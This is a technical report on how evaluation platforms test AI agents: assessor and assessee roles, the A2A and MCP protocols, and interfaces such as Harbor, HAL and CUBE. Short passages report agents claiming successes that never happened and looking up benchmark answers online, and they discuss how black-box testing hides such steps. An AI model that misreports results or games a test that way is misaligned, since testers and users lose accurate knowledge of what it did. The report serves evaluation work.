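# Evaluation platforms for AI agents: how assessors test assessees

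## What an agent assessment is and who takes part

An agent assessment is a test in which a program sets tasks for an AI agent, lets the agent act on a controlled system such as a copy of an airline's booking database, and scores what the agent did. An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act as well as write. Evaluation platforms host these tests, run agents on them and publish the scores, usually on a leaderboard. On some platforms, the testing program is itself an agent. The main example is AgentBeats, from the University of California, Berkeley.

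### Agents, agent harnesses and benchmarks

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) starts from the bare language model, which keeps no memory between calls and cannot act on its own. An agent puts that model inside a loop. The model reads the current state and chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model sees the result before choosing again. Most actions are calls to tools, which are functions such as a flight search or a command line. The agent harness is the software that runs the loop, passes on the tool calls and manages what the model sees at each step.

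*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) sets a stricter test. A harness must have a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; a way to decide what enters and leaves the model's limited working text; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions, such as a step limit in ordinary code. A system without the loop stops after one answer, and nobody can tell whether an agent did what it reports unless there is such a control. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness more broadly, as everything except the model, including prompts. By either definition, Claude Code, a commercial coding product, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it.

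The same model can do well in one set-up and badly in another. Wiedmann and colleagues gave a coding agent four scientific tasks and varied the information it received, its use of reasoning, the instructions to check its own work, its time limit and the size of its model. In their main experiments, the information mattered most, more than the time limit or the choice among three model sizes. A score therefore describes a particular combination of model, harness and instructions, and attributing it to the model alone can mislead.

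A benchmark consists of a set of tasks, an environment in which to attempt them, and a scoring rule. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a code repository, a website or a simulated customer database. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) uses a similar working definition, with a fixed set of multi-step tasks and a grader that runs as a program. Its examples include SWE-bench (software repair), WebArena (websites) and OSWorld (desktop computers).

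### Why agents are harder to test than text answers

To grade a model on exam questions, a tester sends it each question and compares the reply with an answer key. The reply changes nothing in the world, and the tester can grade the same reply again a year later.

An agent works through many steps, and each step changes the conditions for the next. An agent that misreads a booking code at the second step may carry out the next thirty steps correctly but on the wrong reservation. An attempt is one run of one agent on one task, and two attempts at the same task can diverge early and have different outcomes. The tester also has to restore the environment before every attempt, or the second agent will start with a reservation that the first has already changed.

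An agent can also cause side effects that its closing message doesn't mention, such as cancelling a stranger's ticket while doing what the customer wanted. Macedo describes agents that hit an obstacle and report a success that never happened, and recommends using ordinary code to check the claim against the real state of the system. This advice is about agents in use, but it applies equally to scoring, because a grader that reads only the final message will reward a confident false report.

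Chance also has a large effect on results. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each configuration five times on each task. In 42% of configurations, some runs submitted an answer before time ran out and others did not. The share of runs that finished ranged from 62% on a task about folding RNA molecules to 95% on multiple-choice astronomy questions. They conclude that a reliable comparison takes about five runs per configuration. That number comes from four tasks and one family of models, so it may not hold for other tasks or models, but a single run is clearly weak evidence.

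Repeating attempts costs money. The main experiments comprised 8,640 attempts, each limited to 5, 10 or 20 minutes. If every attempt had used its full time, the total would have been 1,680 hours, with a graphics processor reserved for the agent throughout. In many assessments, the assessor also pays for a second model that plays a customer or helps with the grading.

### One task from instruction to score

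Six parties take part in a typical assessment, three of them human and three of them software.

| Role | Who or what | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark author | Person or team | Writes the tasks, the environment and the scoring rule |
| Submitter | Person or team | Enters an agent for the test |
| Platform operator | Organisation | Keeps the register of agents and publishes scores |
| Runner | Program | Launches assessor and assessee, enforces limits and records what happens |
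| Assessor | Agent or program | Sets the tasks, controls the environment and computes the score |
| Assessee | Agent | Attempts the tasks |

The airline task below is invented, but its outline follows a real assessor, RDI Foundation's *Tau2 Green Agent*, which tests customer-service agents in airline, retail and telecom settings.

The benchmark author creates a small database in which a passenger, Ana Ruiz, holds a ticket from Lisbon to Boston on 3 May. Two flights leave on 5 May, one for $80 more and one for $140 more. A page of airline policy requires agents to get the customer's consent before charging a card. A separate brief, which the assessee never sees, describes the customer. Ruiz wants to travel on 5 May, will pay at most $100 extra, and gives the booking code only when asked. The scoring rule requires the reservation to show the flight that costs $80 more, the card to show a single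 $80 charge, and every other record to be unchanged.

A company submits a customer-service agent it has built. The runner starts the assessor and the assessee, gives the assessor the assessee's address, and begins recording. The assessor loads a fresh copy of the database and sends the assessee the policy and the customer's opening line, a request to move a flight. The assessee asks for the booking code. The assessor passes the question to the simulated customer, a language model working from the author's brief, and sends back the reply. The assessee looks up the reservation with one tool, searches for flights with another, and offers two options. The customer says $140 is too much and agrees to the cheaper flight. The assessee makes the change and reports that it has finished. RDI Foundation's assessor allows up to 200 steps for this kind of task unless the submitter sets another limit.

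The assessor then inspects the database. If the assessee told Ruiz everything was settled but never called the tool that changes bookings, the attempt fails, even if the conversation was courteous. The final database doesn't show whether Ruiz agreed before the charge or after it. To check that, the assessor needs code or a model judge (a language model used for scoring) to read the trajectory, which is the step-by-step record of messages, tool calls and results. The assessor repeats the procedure for the other tasks and returns a pass rate, which the platform operator publishes.

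One team may hold several of these roles. On AgentBeats, an assessor's author also keeps the leaderboard's data and decides which results to admit, according to the platform's tutorial.

### How the assessor became a separate program

Earlier agent benchmarks had no separate assessee in this sense. The AgentBeats documentation describes Tau-Bench, SWE-Bench, OSWorld and BrowserGym as benchmarks designed mainly to test models in a fixed harness. In the airline example, the benchmark's own code would call the model, read its reply, run the tool it chose, add the result to the conversation and call the model again. The task logic and agent loop would be one program, and a tester could swap models by changing a name in a settings file.

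That arrangement works well for comparing models, because everything else stays the same. But the agent of the company in the example might use one model to talk to customers and another to approve charges, and the benchmark has no way to connect to such an agent. The company must rewrite its agent for each benchmark, and the version it tests may differ from the one its customers use.

In 2025 the AgentBeats team proposed separating the assessor from the assessee, an approach it called agentified agent assessment (AAA). The assessor handles the tasks, the environment and the scoring, while the assessee keeps its own harness, whatever its design. The two communicate only through two public standards, A2A and MCP. *AgentBeats* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) says that conventional benchmarking defines one interface for the benchmark and another for the agent, while AAA needs a single interface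 for both. It reports that a five-month open competition drew 298 assessors in 12 categories and 467 assessees. Those counts show that many teams could build to the interface, but they don't measure how accurately the assessors scored.

Despite its name, an assessor agent may contain no language model. The AgentBeats developer guide allows any programming language or framework, provided that the agent answers A2A requests, and it advises developers to keep the assessor light and leave the heavy work to the assessee. In the guide's sample debate between two agents, the assessor does use a language model to pick the winner.

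AgentBeats also claims that AAA scores directly reflect performance in production. A common interface removes one difference between testing and production, because the agent does not have to be rewritten for the test. But in the airline example, the customer is still simulated, and the database is still small and made up.

The two roles have several names. The AgentBeats guides call the assessor the green agent and the assessee the purple agent, though OUNLP (2025), a research lab that took part in the competition, called the assessee the "white agent". Liu and colleagues use "judge agents" and "subject agents". *Agent Evaluation Should Be Agentified for Openness, Standardization, and Reproducibility*, the project's position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, uses "assessor agents". In security games, red agents attack and blue agents defend, and both are assessees. This report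 uses "assessor" and "assessee", the plainest of these terms.

### A2A: handing a task to another agent

A2A (Agent2Agent) is a set of rules for how one agent gives work to another over a network. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces it to four objects. An agent card is a small file, normally at a fixed web address, that states what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A task is a unit of work with an identifier, a history and a current state. A message carries text, files, links or structured data between the two agents. An artifact is what the task produces, such as a report or a piece of code.

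In the airline example, the assessor reads the assessee's card, sends a message with the policy and the customer's request, and follows the task that the assessee opens. The task may move from "submitted" to "working", and to "input required" whenever the assessee needs an answer from the customer. It ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected", so the assessor can record a refusal separately from a failure. AgentBeats uses the same protocol to start the assessor, which receives the request to begin the assessment as an A2A message and returns the scores as an artifact.

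A2A treats the called agent as opaque, so the caller gets no access to its tools, memory, model or plans. The company can therefore enter its agent without revealing how it works. The assessor sees only what the assessee sends and what it does in the environment, unless the assessee shares more.

### MCP: finding and calling tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers the connection between an agent and its tools. An MCP server offers tools, resources (data to read) and prompts, according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026). An agent can get the list of tools with a tools/list request (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2026) and use a tool with tools/call, giving the tool's name and arguments. The airline assessor might offer one tool to look up a reservation, one to search flights and one to change a booking.

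Since the release of 28 July 2026, MCP no longer keeps a session open between calls, so each request is independent. A server that needs continuity issues an identifier, which the agent passes back with later calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An assessor that runs many attempts at once, each with its own copy of the database, needs such an identifier or a separate server for each attempt. Otherwise, one assessee's booking could appear in another's test.

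*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, as a rule of thumb, using MCP when the system being called is a predictable function and A2A when it has to interpret the request. By this rule, MCP suits the flight search and A2A suits the assessee. The assessor can also use MCP. In *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026), which tests programs written for a scientific computing library, the assessor sends a problem by A2A, receives source files as artifacts, and then uses two MCP tools to compile and run them.

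### Who controls the two protocols

Both protocols come from outside AgentBeats. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects, that June. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 and donated it in December 2025 to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI, the payments company Block and others had set up. A2A moved to the same foundation on 17 August 2026, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that the foundation has more than 250 members, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

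A2A has continued to change under shared ownership. Its first stable version was released on 12 March 2026, and Ghumare warns that almost everything in the 2025 guides is now wrong in its details. Teams in the AgentBeats competition had to submit their assessors by 15 January, according to *AgentBeats Basics*, the notes of a participant, qte77, so those assessors predate the stable version. In practice, two agents that use A2A also need compatible versions of it. An older program gets an error when it contacts an agent built only for the new version, which the newer agent can prevent by advertising both versions on its card.

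The protocols also don't settle what a request means. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 agent protocols and found good support for delivering and formatting messages but little for clearing up ambiguity. In its example, an agent can receive and parse an instruction to book a flight to Springfield without knowing which Springfield is meant. Similarly, if Ana Ruiz asks to fly "on the fifth" and the brief doesn't give the month, an assessee could choose 5 June, follow both protocols correctly and still fail the task. The benchmark author is responsible for preventing this by wording the task, the policy and the customer's brief clearly.

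## Choosing the interface between assessor and assessee

A benchmark can connect its assessor to an assessee through A2A and MCP, an ordinary function call, a shared container, or a set of commands taken from reinforcement learning. The interface determines which components belong to the assessor, and so stay the same for all entrants, and which belong to the assessee and are therefore part of what is tested. The tester has to decide what to test before choosing an interface.

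### Testing a model, a harness or a product

Someone who already has an agent and wants the best model for it needs a fixed harness, which the AgentBeats team objects to. Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers (sealed software environments that start fresh each time), includes one called Terminus-2. According to Harbor's *Core Concepts*, it is a neutral test bed for language models. It gives the model one tool, a terminal session, and runs without human help. It is neutral in that every model gets the same treatment, but a model trained on a richer set of tools may still do worse in Terminus-2 than in its developer's own product.

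Testers often haven't used the same harness for every model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, picked nine benchmarks and looked for earlier results on the models they planned to test. Only two of the nine had results for four or more of those models in the same harness.

A team choosing between harnesses instead needs to keep the model and tools fixed while changing the loop around them. When *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran one model in nine harnesses on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, success rates ranged from 35% to 85%.

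A buyer cares about the product as sold, which may combine several models with private instructions and tools that the vendor won't reveal. The tester therefore needs an interface that leaves all of it in place. The tester can then learn whether the product works but can't attribute the result to any one part. Replacing every agent's tools with a standard set would make it fair to compare harnesses, but the test would no longer measure the product as sold, because the vendor's tools are part of what the buyer is paying for.

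### Sending messages to an independent agent

Agentified assessment suits the buyer's case. On AgentBeats, the message that starts an assessment lists a network address for each role in the test, along with settings such as the number of tasks. The assessor contacts the assessees at those addresses and reports progress. The AgentBeats tutorial requires results in JSON, a common text format for structured data, but lets the assessor's author choose their layout.

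The assessee always runs its own control loop, but who owns the tools varies. For the airline task, the assessor has to own the booking database, so it would supply the tools, for instance through an MCP server, and watch the assessee use them. The tutorial calls this a traced environment. In the tutorial's security example, the assessor sends the address of a code repository and asks the assessee to find a vulnerability. The assessee downloads the code, runs its own analysis programs on it, perhaps for a long time, and returns a short report with steps that reproduce the flaw. The assessor only has to run those steps. Other assessments, such as question-and-answer tests, use only messages. Some put several assessees into a negotiation or a game, with the assessor as referee.

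RAIP, the Remote Agent Integration Protocol, is a smaller design on the same principle. *A Protocol-Driven Platform for Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of LLM Agents* describes two web addresses that an agent must provide: /info, which returns the format of its data, and /invoke, which runs a task. The trial of RAIP compared agents with two different internal designs on 30 examples from a course-advice task, using the same data and scoring. Two addresses are enough for a question and an answer, but a task like Ana Ruiz's, where the customer replies several times, would also need a rule for carrying the conversation from one call to the next.

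### Calling the agent as a function

HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from Princeton University, runs the agent on the tester's machines. A developer writes one Python function that receives task identifiers with their data and returns an answer for each task. HAL copies in the files that a task needs, starts the function on a local machine, in a container or on a rented virtual machine, and stops it if it exceeds the benchmark's time limit. HAL then scores the answers using the benchmark's own rule.

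Between the call and the return, the developer has full control of the agent's loop. The agent may use its own tools or those in the benchmark's environment. HAL provides a record of this period that an A2A assessor lacks, because a logging library records the tool calls and each model call, with its token count and cost. This logging takes the developer almost no extra work, as long as the agent calls its models through a software library that the logger supports.

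### Putting a whole coding agent in a container

A Harbor task is a folder with an instruction, a recipe for the container and a test script. The agent works in the container, and afterwards the script checks the result and writes a number, the reward, to a file. Harbor describes these folders as independent of its own software, so other frameworks can run them too.

Harbor's *Agents* describes two ways to connect an agent. An external agent runs outside the container and takes every action on the environment by sending commands through Harbor's interface, one at a time. Its developer keeps control of the agent loop. For an installed agent, Harbor puts the complete program in the container, gives it the instruction and runs it without human input. Most agents connect this way because an installed agent can bring its own tools. Claude Code and other commercial coding agents come ready to run.

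In exchange, Harbor gives up some visibility into what the agent does. The adapter for an installed agent typically fills in Harbor's record of an attempt from the log file the agent wrote, and Harbor's usage statistics include token counts and costs only when agents report them. The test script depends less on honest reporting by the agent, since it can examine the files and programs left in the container.

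One container per task works well for software repair, where each task has its own repository, but badly when tasks share a large environment. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) attributes a gap in Harbor's catalogue to this design. In March 2026, Harbor had more than 46 benchmark adapters but none for WebArena, whose tasks share a group of websites, or for OSWorld, which needs a full desktop computer.

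### Adapting the commands of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, so it needs an environment that can restart many thousands of times. OpenAI's Gym, from 2016, gave such environments a common set of commands. "Reset" starts a task and returns the first observation. "Step" carries out one action and returns the next observation, a reward and a flag that shows whether the task has ended. The training program runs the loop, getting each action from the learner and passing it to the environment.

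Gym's step command makes the agent wait until the action has finished. Lacoste and colleagues give the example of a three-second web search, during which the agent could be planning or running a second search. Their proposed standard, CUBE (Common Unified Benchmark Environments), therefore combines Gym's commands with MCP, which lets an agent start a tool call and continue working before the call finishes.

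To run the airline task with CUBE, the platform would request a copy of the task from the benchmark, receive a network address, and reset the task. The assessee would then request the list of tools and call them through MCP, in the order set by its own loop. When the assessee stops, the platform would call cube/evaluate, which returns the reward, and then cube/close, which cleans up. The tools are part of the benchmark, which must include a default set so that it works as soon as someone installs it. A researcher who wants to compare two ways of controlling a web browser can replace the default tools by changing a setting.

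CUBE is also meant for training, and some of its features need care in a test. Its step command returns a reward with each observation. A learner needs that reward, but it would give an assessee a running hint about its score, so the platform should withhold it from the assessee. The platform should also withhold an optional channel of privileged information, which can contain the right answer or the scoring code. Lacoste and colleagues intend this channel for model judges that diagnose failures.

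The benchmark's author states what the tasks require, such as a container or a virtual machine, and each platform supplies it in its own way. The author can also start a resource-intensive environment once and share it among tasks, which is how CUBE accommodates WebArena. Every package must include a few practice tasks and a scripted agent that solves them, so anyone can check, without paying for a model, that a correct attempt receives the full score.

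Two other frameworks, OpenEnv and NeMo Gym, have similar roots. OpenEnv, from Meta and Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, puts each environment in a container with reset, step and state commands and an MCP connection for tools. It is mainly for creating and sharing training environments, and users must set up any shared services themselves. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym runs the harness, the environment and the model as separate servers that can scale independently, and NVIDIA used it in training its Nemotron 3 models. Lacoste and colleagues count more than 30 environments for OpenEnv and more than 40 for NeMo Gym.

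### Translating between existing agents and benchmarks

The approaches so far require someone to adopt a new interface. Exgentic, which Elron Bandel of IBM Research and colleagues introduced in *General Agent Evaluation* (2026), instead translates between existing interfaces. As Lacoste and colleagues describe it, adapters outside both programs connect each to a common internal protocol, so any supported agent can attempt any supported benchmark without changes to the agent's loop or the benchmark's actions and rules. Exgentic also isolates runs from each other, produces trajectories and cost reports in a standard format, and supplies results to a public leaderboard of general-purpose agents.

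A2E, an engine built by Wang and colleagues, translates between benchmarks and agent harnesses. A benchmark adapter turns each task into a standard record and supplies the tools and the prompt. A harness adapter then converts those tools into the harness's own format, runs the harness's loop, and returns a standard trace with the final answer and the tool calls in order. The nine harnesses in A2E are toolkits for building agents, such as LangGraph and CrewAI. Because the benchmark supplies the tools, A2E is better suited to comparing harnesses than to testing a finished product that has its own tools.

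An adapter can also distort the comparison. CrewAI had the 35% success rate in the τ-bench results. Wang and colleagues gave all nine harnesses matching tools, settings and limits, which rules out several possible explanations for that score, but the adapter could still be responsible. If the code that converts tools for CrewAI handles some of them badly, the score will look like a weakness of CrewAI.

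### How much work a shared interface saves

Complaints about the interface predate all of these designs. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) reported that evaluation scripts relied on assumptions that did not hold for some agents, and that agent developers sometimes had to rewrite the scripts to take part. It placed most of the responsibility for fixing this on benchmark developers.

A shared interface reduces the number of adapters needed to connect agents to benchmarks. If 10 agents attempt 20 benchmarks and every pairing needs its own adapter, the total is 10 × 20 = 200 adapters. With a shared protocol, each agent and each benchmark needs only one adapter, so the total is 10 + 20 = 30. Adding an eleventh agent would require 20 more adapters without the shared protocol, but only one more with it.

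Kapoor and colleagues found that, before HAL existed, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. If every adapter took that long, one person would need almost four years to write 200 adapters and about seven months to write 30. The real difference is probably smaller, because the author of an adapter for one pairing can take shortcuts, while an adapter for a shared protocol has to work with agents or benchmarks that its author has never seen.

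The saving from a protocol also depends on whose work is counted. Without a protocol, a company with one agent and 20 benchmarks needs 20 adapters. With a protocol, the company writes only one, but the benchmark authors write 20, bringing the total to 21. The overall work falls only once many agents use the same benchmarks.

CUBE reduces the work of connecting benchmarks to platforms, rather than agents to benchmarks as AAA does. Its supporters use the same multiplication to argue for it. The AI Alliance, which hosts CUBE's code, counts 307 published agent benchmarks and multiplies them by the number of platforms. For the four platforms it names (NeMo Gym, AgentBeats, Harbor and OpenEnv), that would mean 1,228 connectors, compared with 311 under a common standard.

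Neither calculation includes testing. A2E's 32 adapters, 23 for benchmarks and 9 for harnesses, yield 207 combinations. Wang and colleagues caution that a combination's presence in their registry does not mean it has passed an end-to-end test, so someone still has to test the pairings that matter. Each converted benchmark also needs a check that its scores have not shifted, and Harbor's *Adapters (Agent Guide)* requires every contribution to include the results of such a check.

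### What a black box hides

A2A hides the assessee's internal workings, so the airline assessor would see each message to the customer and each call to the assessor's booking tools, but not the assessee's reasoning between calls or its use of its own tools.

The assessor doesn't receive the assessee's model costs either. Developers on AgentBeats supply their own keys for commercial models, so the charges go to their accounts. The airline assessor from RDI Foundation returns a pass rate, a reward for each task and timings, but no costs. This omission matters because cost can reverse a buying decision. Kapoor and colleagues found that on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30%, while its smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

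Hidden steps matter most when an agent reaches the right answer in the wrong way. Kapoor's team used a language model to help read the logs of four benchmarks. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, and some had booked flights with the wrong credit card. An A2A assessor would catch the wrong card because the charge would appear in the assessor's database, but it would miss the search for answers if the assessee had its own web connection.

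As a partial remedy, the AgentBeats tutorial encourages assessees to send progress reports and intermediate findings as A2A updates, which the platform displays while the assessment runs. These updates help a developer find a fault, but they are weak evidence for a score because they are voluntary and come from the agent under test.

Looking inside an agent can change it. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, connects outside harnesses partly through proxies, programs that relay traffic between an agent and its model. Wang and colleagues warn that a proxy may alter the model's settings or the route its calls take, so that the tester records a slightly different agent. The HAL leaderboard has a similar problem. Kapoor's team edited harnesses to work with models from several providers and to avoid failing silently. These changes make comparisons between models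 fairer, but the agent on the leaderboard is not quite the one its developer wrote.

How much a black-box interface limits a tester depends on the scoring rule. In the airline task, the customer's consent passes through the assessor as a message and the charge as a tool call, so the assessor can check whether the consent came before the charge without knowing anything about the assessee's design. To enforce a rule against looking up answers online or a limit on spending, the tester needs to control the assessee's network and model access, or choose an interface such as HAL's.

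### Why a wrapper is still an adapter

An agent with A2A still needs some integration and adaptation before it can be assessed, although the introduction to AAA by AgentBeats says that any such agent can enter "without any custom integration or benchmark-specific adaptation". The developer must put an A2A server around the agent, package it in a container that accepts certain start-up options, and make sure that it keeps no memory from earlier assessments. The airline company must also get its agent to use the test's booking tools instead of its real reservation system. A2A standardises how messages are delivered but not what they contain, so one assessor may expect a file and another a sentence.

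The code that connects an agent to a simple interface can still do a lot. HAL's interface is a single function, but the script Nicholas Carlini contributed to connect Claude Code to it for CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing the results of scientific papers, runs to well over a hundred lines. The script names the benchmark in the prompt, tells the agent not to round numbers or alter the labels in its answer, and specifies where to save the file. If no valid answer appears, it resumes the session and tells the agent to finish, for up to three tries of an hour each. It also composes a warning about a tool call that broke the previous try, but never passes it to Claude Code.

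Each of these decisions could change the score, and none of them is part of Claude Code. Another programmer wrapping Claude Code might allow one try and say nothing about rounding, and the result would still carry the same product name.

Defenders of AAA can answer that a company writes an A2A wrapper once and can then reuse it. Advice such as "do not round" belongs in the assessor's message, where every assessee will receive it. This would be a clear improvement over 20 private scripts. But how much work it saves depends on how many assessees run unchanged against several assessors, and the turnout in the AgentBeats competition doesn't show how many did.

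### Combining AAA and CUBE

Lacoste and colleagues present CUBE as compatible with AAA, since the two standards cover different connections. An AgentBeats assessor could load a CUBE benchmark through a small connector. The assessor would use CUBE's commands to create and score the task, but would send the task to the assessee over A2A, so the assessee would need no CUBE-specific support.

A connector would give benchmark authors less to do. An AgentBeats benchmark author currently writes an assessor, which includes the environment, the scoring and the A2A conversation. With a connector, the author could write a CUBE package and leave the conversation to an assessor that somebody else maintains. One general assessor might serve many benchmarks, though a task with a simulated customer would still need its own instructions about who speaks when.

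The two teams overlap, so they are more likely to cooperate, but the endorsement is less independent. Lacoste co-wrote the AgentBeats paper, and Dawn Song of Berkeley co-wrote both papers.

CUBE's main difficulty is adoption. Platforms have little reason to support a standard that few benchmarks use, and benchmark authors have little reason to adopt one that few platforms support. Lacoste and colleagues hope to solve this by converting popular benchmarks themselves and recruiting platforms in advance. The AI Alliance reports ten converted benchmarks, about 3% of the 307 it counts.

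### Doing without a new standard

CUBE discusses three alternatives to its proposal. One is to let the platforms compete until a winner emerges. The paper predicts no single winner, because the platforms already specialise in training, evaluation or particular kinds of task. Researchers would then choose a platform for its catalogue of benchmarks, regardless of the platform's quality.

Harbor's task format, however, is evidence that a format can spread without a committee, because people find it useful. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* documents a package that runs Harbor tasks in Inspect, and NVIDIA has built a runner for them into its own evaluation kit, even though the AI Alliance lists NVIDIA among CUBE's main institutions. But Harbor's format spreads only to tasks that fit it, so it leaves out benchmarks with large shared environments.

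Another option is to write converters between the existing formats. Lacoste and colleagues object that this moves the burden without removing it, since someone must still write a converter for every pair. That is true of direct conversion, where converting each of five formats into the other four takes 5 × 4 = 20 converters. A translator with a common form in the middle, like Exgentic or A2E, needs only 10, because each format needs one converter into the common form and one out of it. The converters must still be maintained, since their authors don't control the outside formats and any change to one can break a converter.

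The field could also agree on fewer benchmarks and study them in more depth. With five benchmarks instead of 20, 10 agents would need only 50 adapters, even if every agent-benchmark pair needed its own. Lacoste and colleagues reply that developers would tune their agents to the chosen few, and that a fixed set stops reflecting real use as agents improve. Princeton University's *HAL* offers some support for this. Its team declared CORE-Bench solved after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored far higher in Claude Code than in HAL's original harness. A small set of benchmarks would need regular replacement, and each new benchmark would need new adapters.

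CUBE concedes that critics might prefer Gym without MCP, fewer layers, or messages in place of direct commands, but argues that having some standard matters more than adopting CUBE. For a tester choosing now, the decision depends mostly on the test's purpose and what the assessor must be able to see.

### Which interface suits which test

| Purpose of the test | Suitable interface | Who owns the tools | Who owns the loop | What the tester can record |
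|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare models | One fixed harness, such as Terminus-2 in Harbor | Tester | Tester | Model calls and commands |
| Compare harnesses with one model | A translator, such as A2E or Exgentic | Benchmark | Harness | Tool calls, answers and costs |
| Compare agents on cost as well as success | HAL's function | Agent or benchmark | Agent | Model calls with their costs, and tool calls |
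| Test a coding product that the tester can install | Harbor, as an installed agent | Product | Product | Final state of the container, plus the product's own log |
| Test a product whose design is secret, or several agents together | AAA, through A2A and MCP | Assessor, assessee or both | Assessee | Messages, calls to the assessor's tools, and the final state of the assessor's environment |
| Test a service that answers single requests | RAIP | Assessee | Assessee | Answers |
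| Use the same tasks for testing and training | CUBE, or OpenEnv and NeMo Gym where training comes first | Benchmark | Agent or training program | Actions, observations and rewards |

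## Building an assessor

An A2A assessor follows the same steps whatever it tests. It loads a task and its scoring rules, prepares the environment, sends the task, enforces limits, collects the result, scores it, and writes a machine-readable record. The benchmark author makes a choice at each step, many of which can change the score.

### Specifying the task and the evidence

A task specification contains the instruction for the assessee and the conditions that the assessor will check. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends wording it so that two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. The instruction also has to mention everything the assessor checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found that a task could require a script without specifying where to save it, even though the tests checked only one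 location. An agent could then write a good script but fail because it saved the script somewhere else.

Authors may deliberately leave out details that an expert would work out. PETSCAGENT-BENCH, the benchmark for scientific code presented in *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc*, doesn't tell the assessee which solver to use or warn it that an equation is hard to solve by ordinary methods. A file location should still be given, because expertise wouldn't reveal it.

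Before the runs, the author should also decide what evidence is needed to check each condition, because it may not be saved otherwise. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The money should move exactly once, only the authorised order should change, and if the order's ownership is unclear, the agent should get an answer before acting. The first two conditions can be checked from the final database, given a full list of transactions, but the third requires a record of events in sequence.

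### Preparing and resetting the environment

For the airline task, the assessor prepares by loading a fresh copy of the booking database. The author can build the data into the assessor's container image or have the assessor download it at the start of each run. RDI Foundation builds it in, so a given version of the image always uses the same tasks, but each correction requires a new image. RDI Foundation's *BrowseComp-Plus Green Agent*, an assessor for research questions, also has the reference answers in its image, so the operator has to keep assessees from reading them.

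Builders also choose how much of the environment the assessor provides. The BrowseComp-Plus assessor provides no search engine, so each assessee uses its own. This keeps the assessor small, but one agent may beat another only because its search engine is better. PETSCAGENT-BENCH compiles every program against the same installation of the PETSc library, so no agent gains an advantage from a better installation.

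To keep simultaneous assessments apart, AgentBeats advises developers to label temporary files and database entries with the identifier that A2A gives each task.

### Sending the task

An assessor can send the whole task in one message or spread it over a conversation. AgentBeats recommends few, substantial messages, because the agents may be on different continents and every exchange adds delay. It also recommends that an agent download a large dataset and process it locally, instead of receiving it piece by piece through another agent.

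The author must also decide whether the assessee gets feedback. PETSCAGENT-BENCH sends each problem once and returns no compiler errors, so it measures an unaided first attempt. A working programmer would read the error and fix the code. To test that ability, the author would return the compiler's output and allow another try, but runs would take longer and there would be one more setting to keep the same for every assessee.

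### Simulated users

The customer in the airline task is a simulated user, a language model that plays a person described in the author's brief. Sierra, which created τ-bench, combines simulated users with realistic databases and written policies. The simulated user is part of the assessor because its replies are part of the task. For example, the airline test would be easier if Ana Ruiz gave her booking code without being asked.

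According to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*, the simulated user in τ-bench reads the conversation but not the agent's tool calls, so an agent that finds a cheaper flight has to tell the user about it. The simulated user ends the conversation by writing a reserved marker, which the assessor recognises.

RDI Foundation's airline assessor creates a new simulated user for each task. By default, it uses OpenAI's GPT-4o mini at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's wording most repeatable, but whoever starts the assessment can choose another model in the request. A more forthcoming model might raise the pass rate, so a leaderboard should require the same model for every assessment or show which one was used. Sierra audited its own simulated users and found that they made mistakes, such as ending a conversation early.

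The alternative is a script of prepared replies. It treats every assessee the same and costs nothing to run, but it can't answer questions its author didn't foresee, so it suits tasks with one or two predictable questions.

### Enforcing limits

An assessor can limit steps, time, or the amount of text a model produces. According to systems-analysis.ru, the original τ-bench experiments allowed 30 agent actions per attempt, counting both messages and tool calls. Gao allowed eight model requests, 512 output tokens (short pieces of text) per request, and 180 seconds.

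A step limit allows every agent the same number of steps on any computer. How much an agent can do within a time limit depends on the speed of the machine and the network, but without a time limit, an assessee that stops responding can hold up the whole assessment. A token limit controls cost most directly, but an A2A assessor can't enforce one because it can't see the assessee's model calls.

If a limit is too tight, the test measures the effect of the limit rather than the agent's ability. PETSCAGENT-BENCH raised the models' output limit from the default of 4,096 tokens to 32,000 because the default cut off the longest programs, which made them useless.

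### Collecting the result

The result may be a file, a message, or the state in which the assessee left the environment. When it is a message, the assessor has to find the answer in the surrounding text. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (Ni, Xiao and Liang, 2026) describes an assessor for problems in which a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some premises. The assessor uses a fixed rule to extract the label from the reply. If it finds no label, it records a parsing error, which readers can tell apart from a mistake in logic.

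It helps to save the raw result before scoring it. The PETSCAGENT-BENCH team kept the programs from one run and later gave them to a second model judge. The two judges' scores differed by 1.1 points on average, and because both judges scored the same programs, the team could be sure that none of the difference came from new code.

### Scoring by state, tests, reference answers or a model judge

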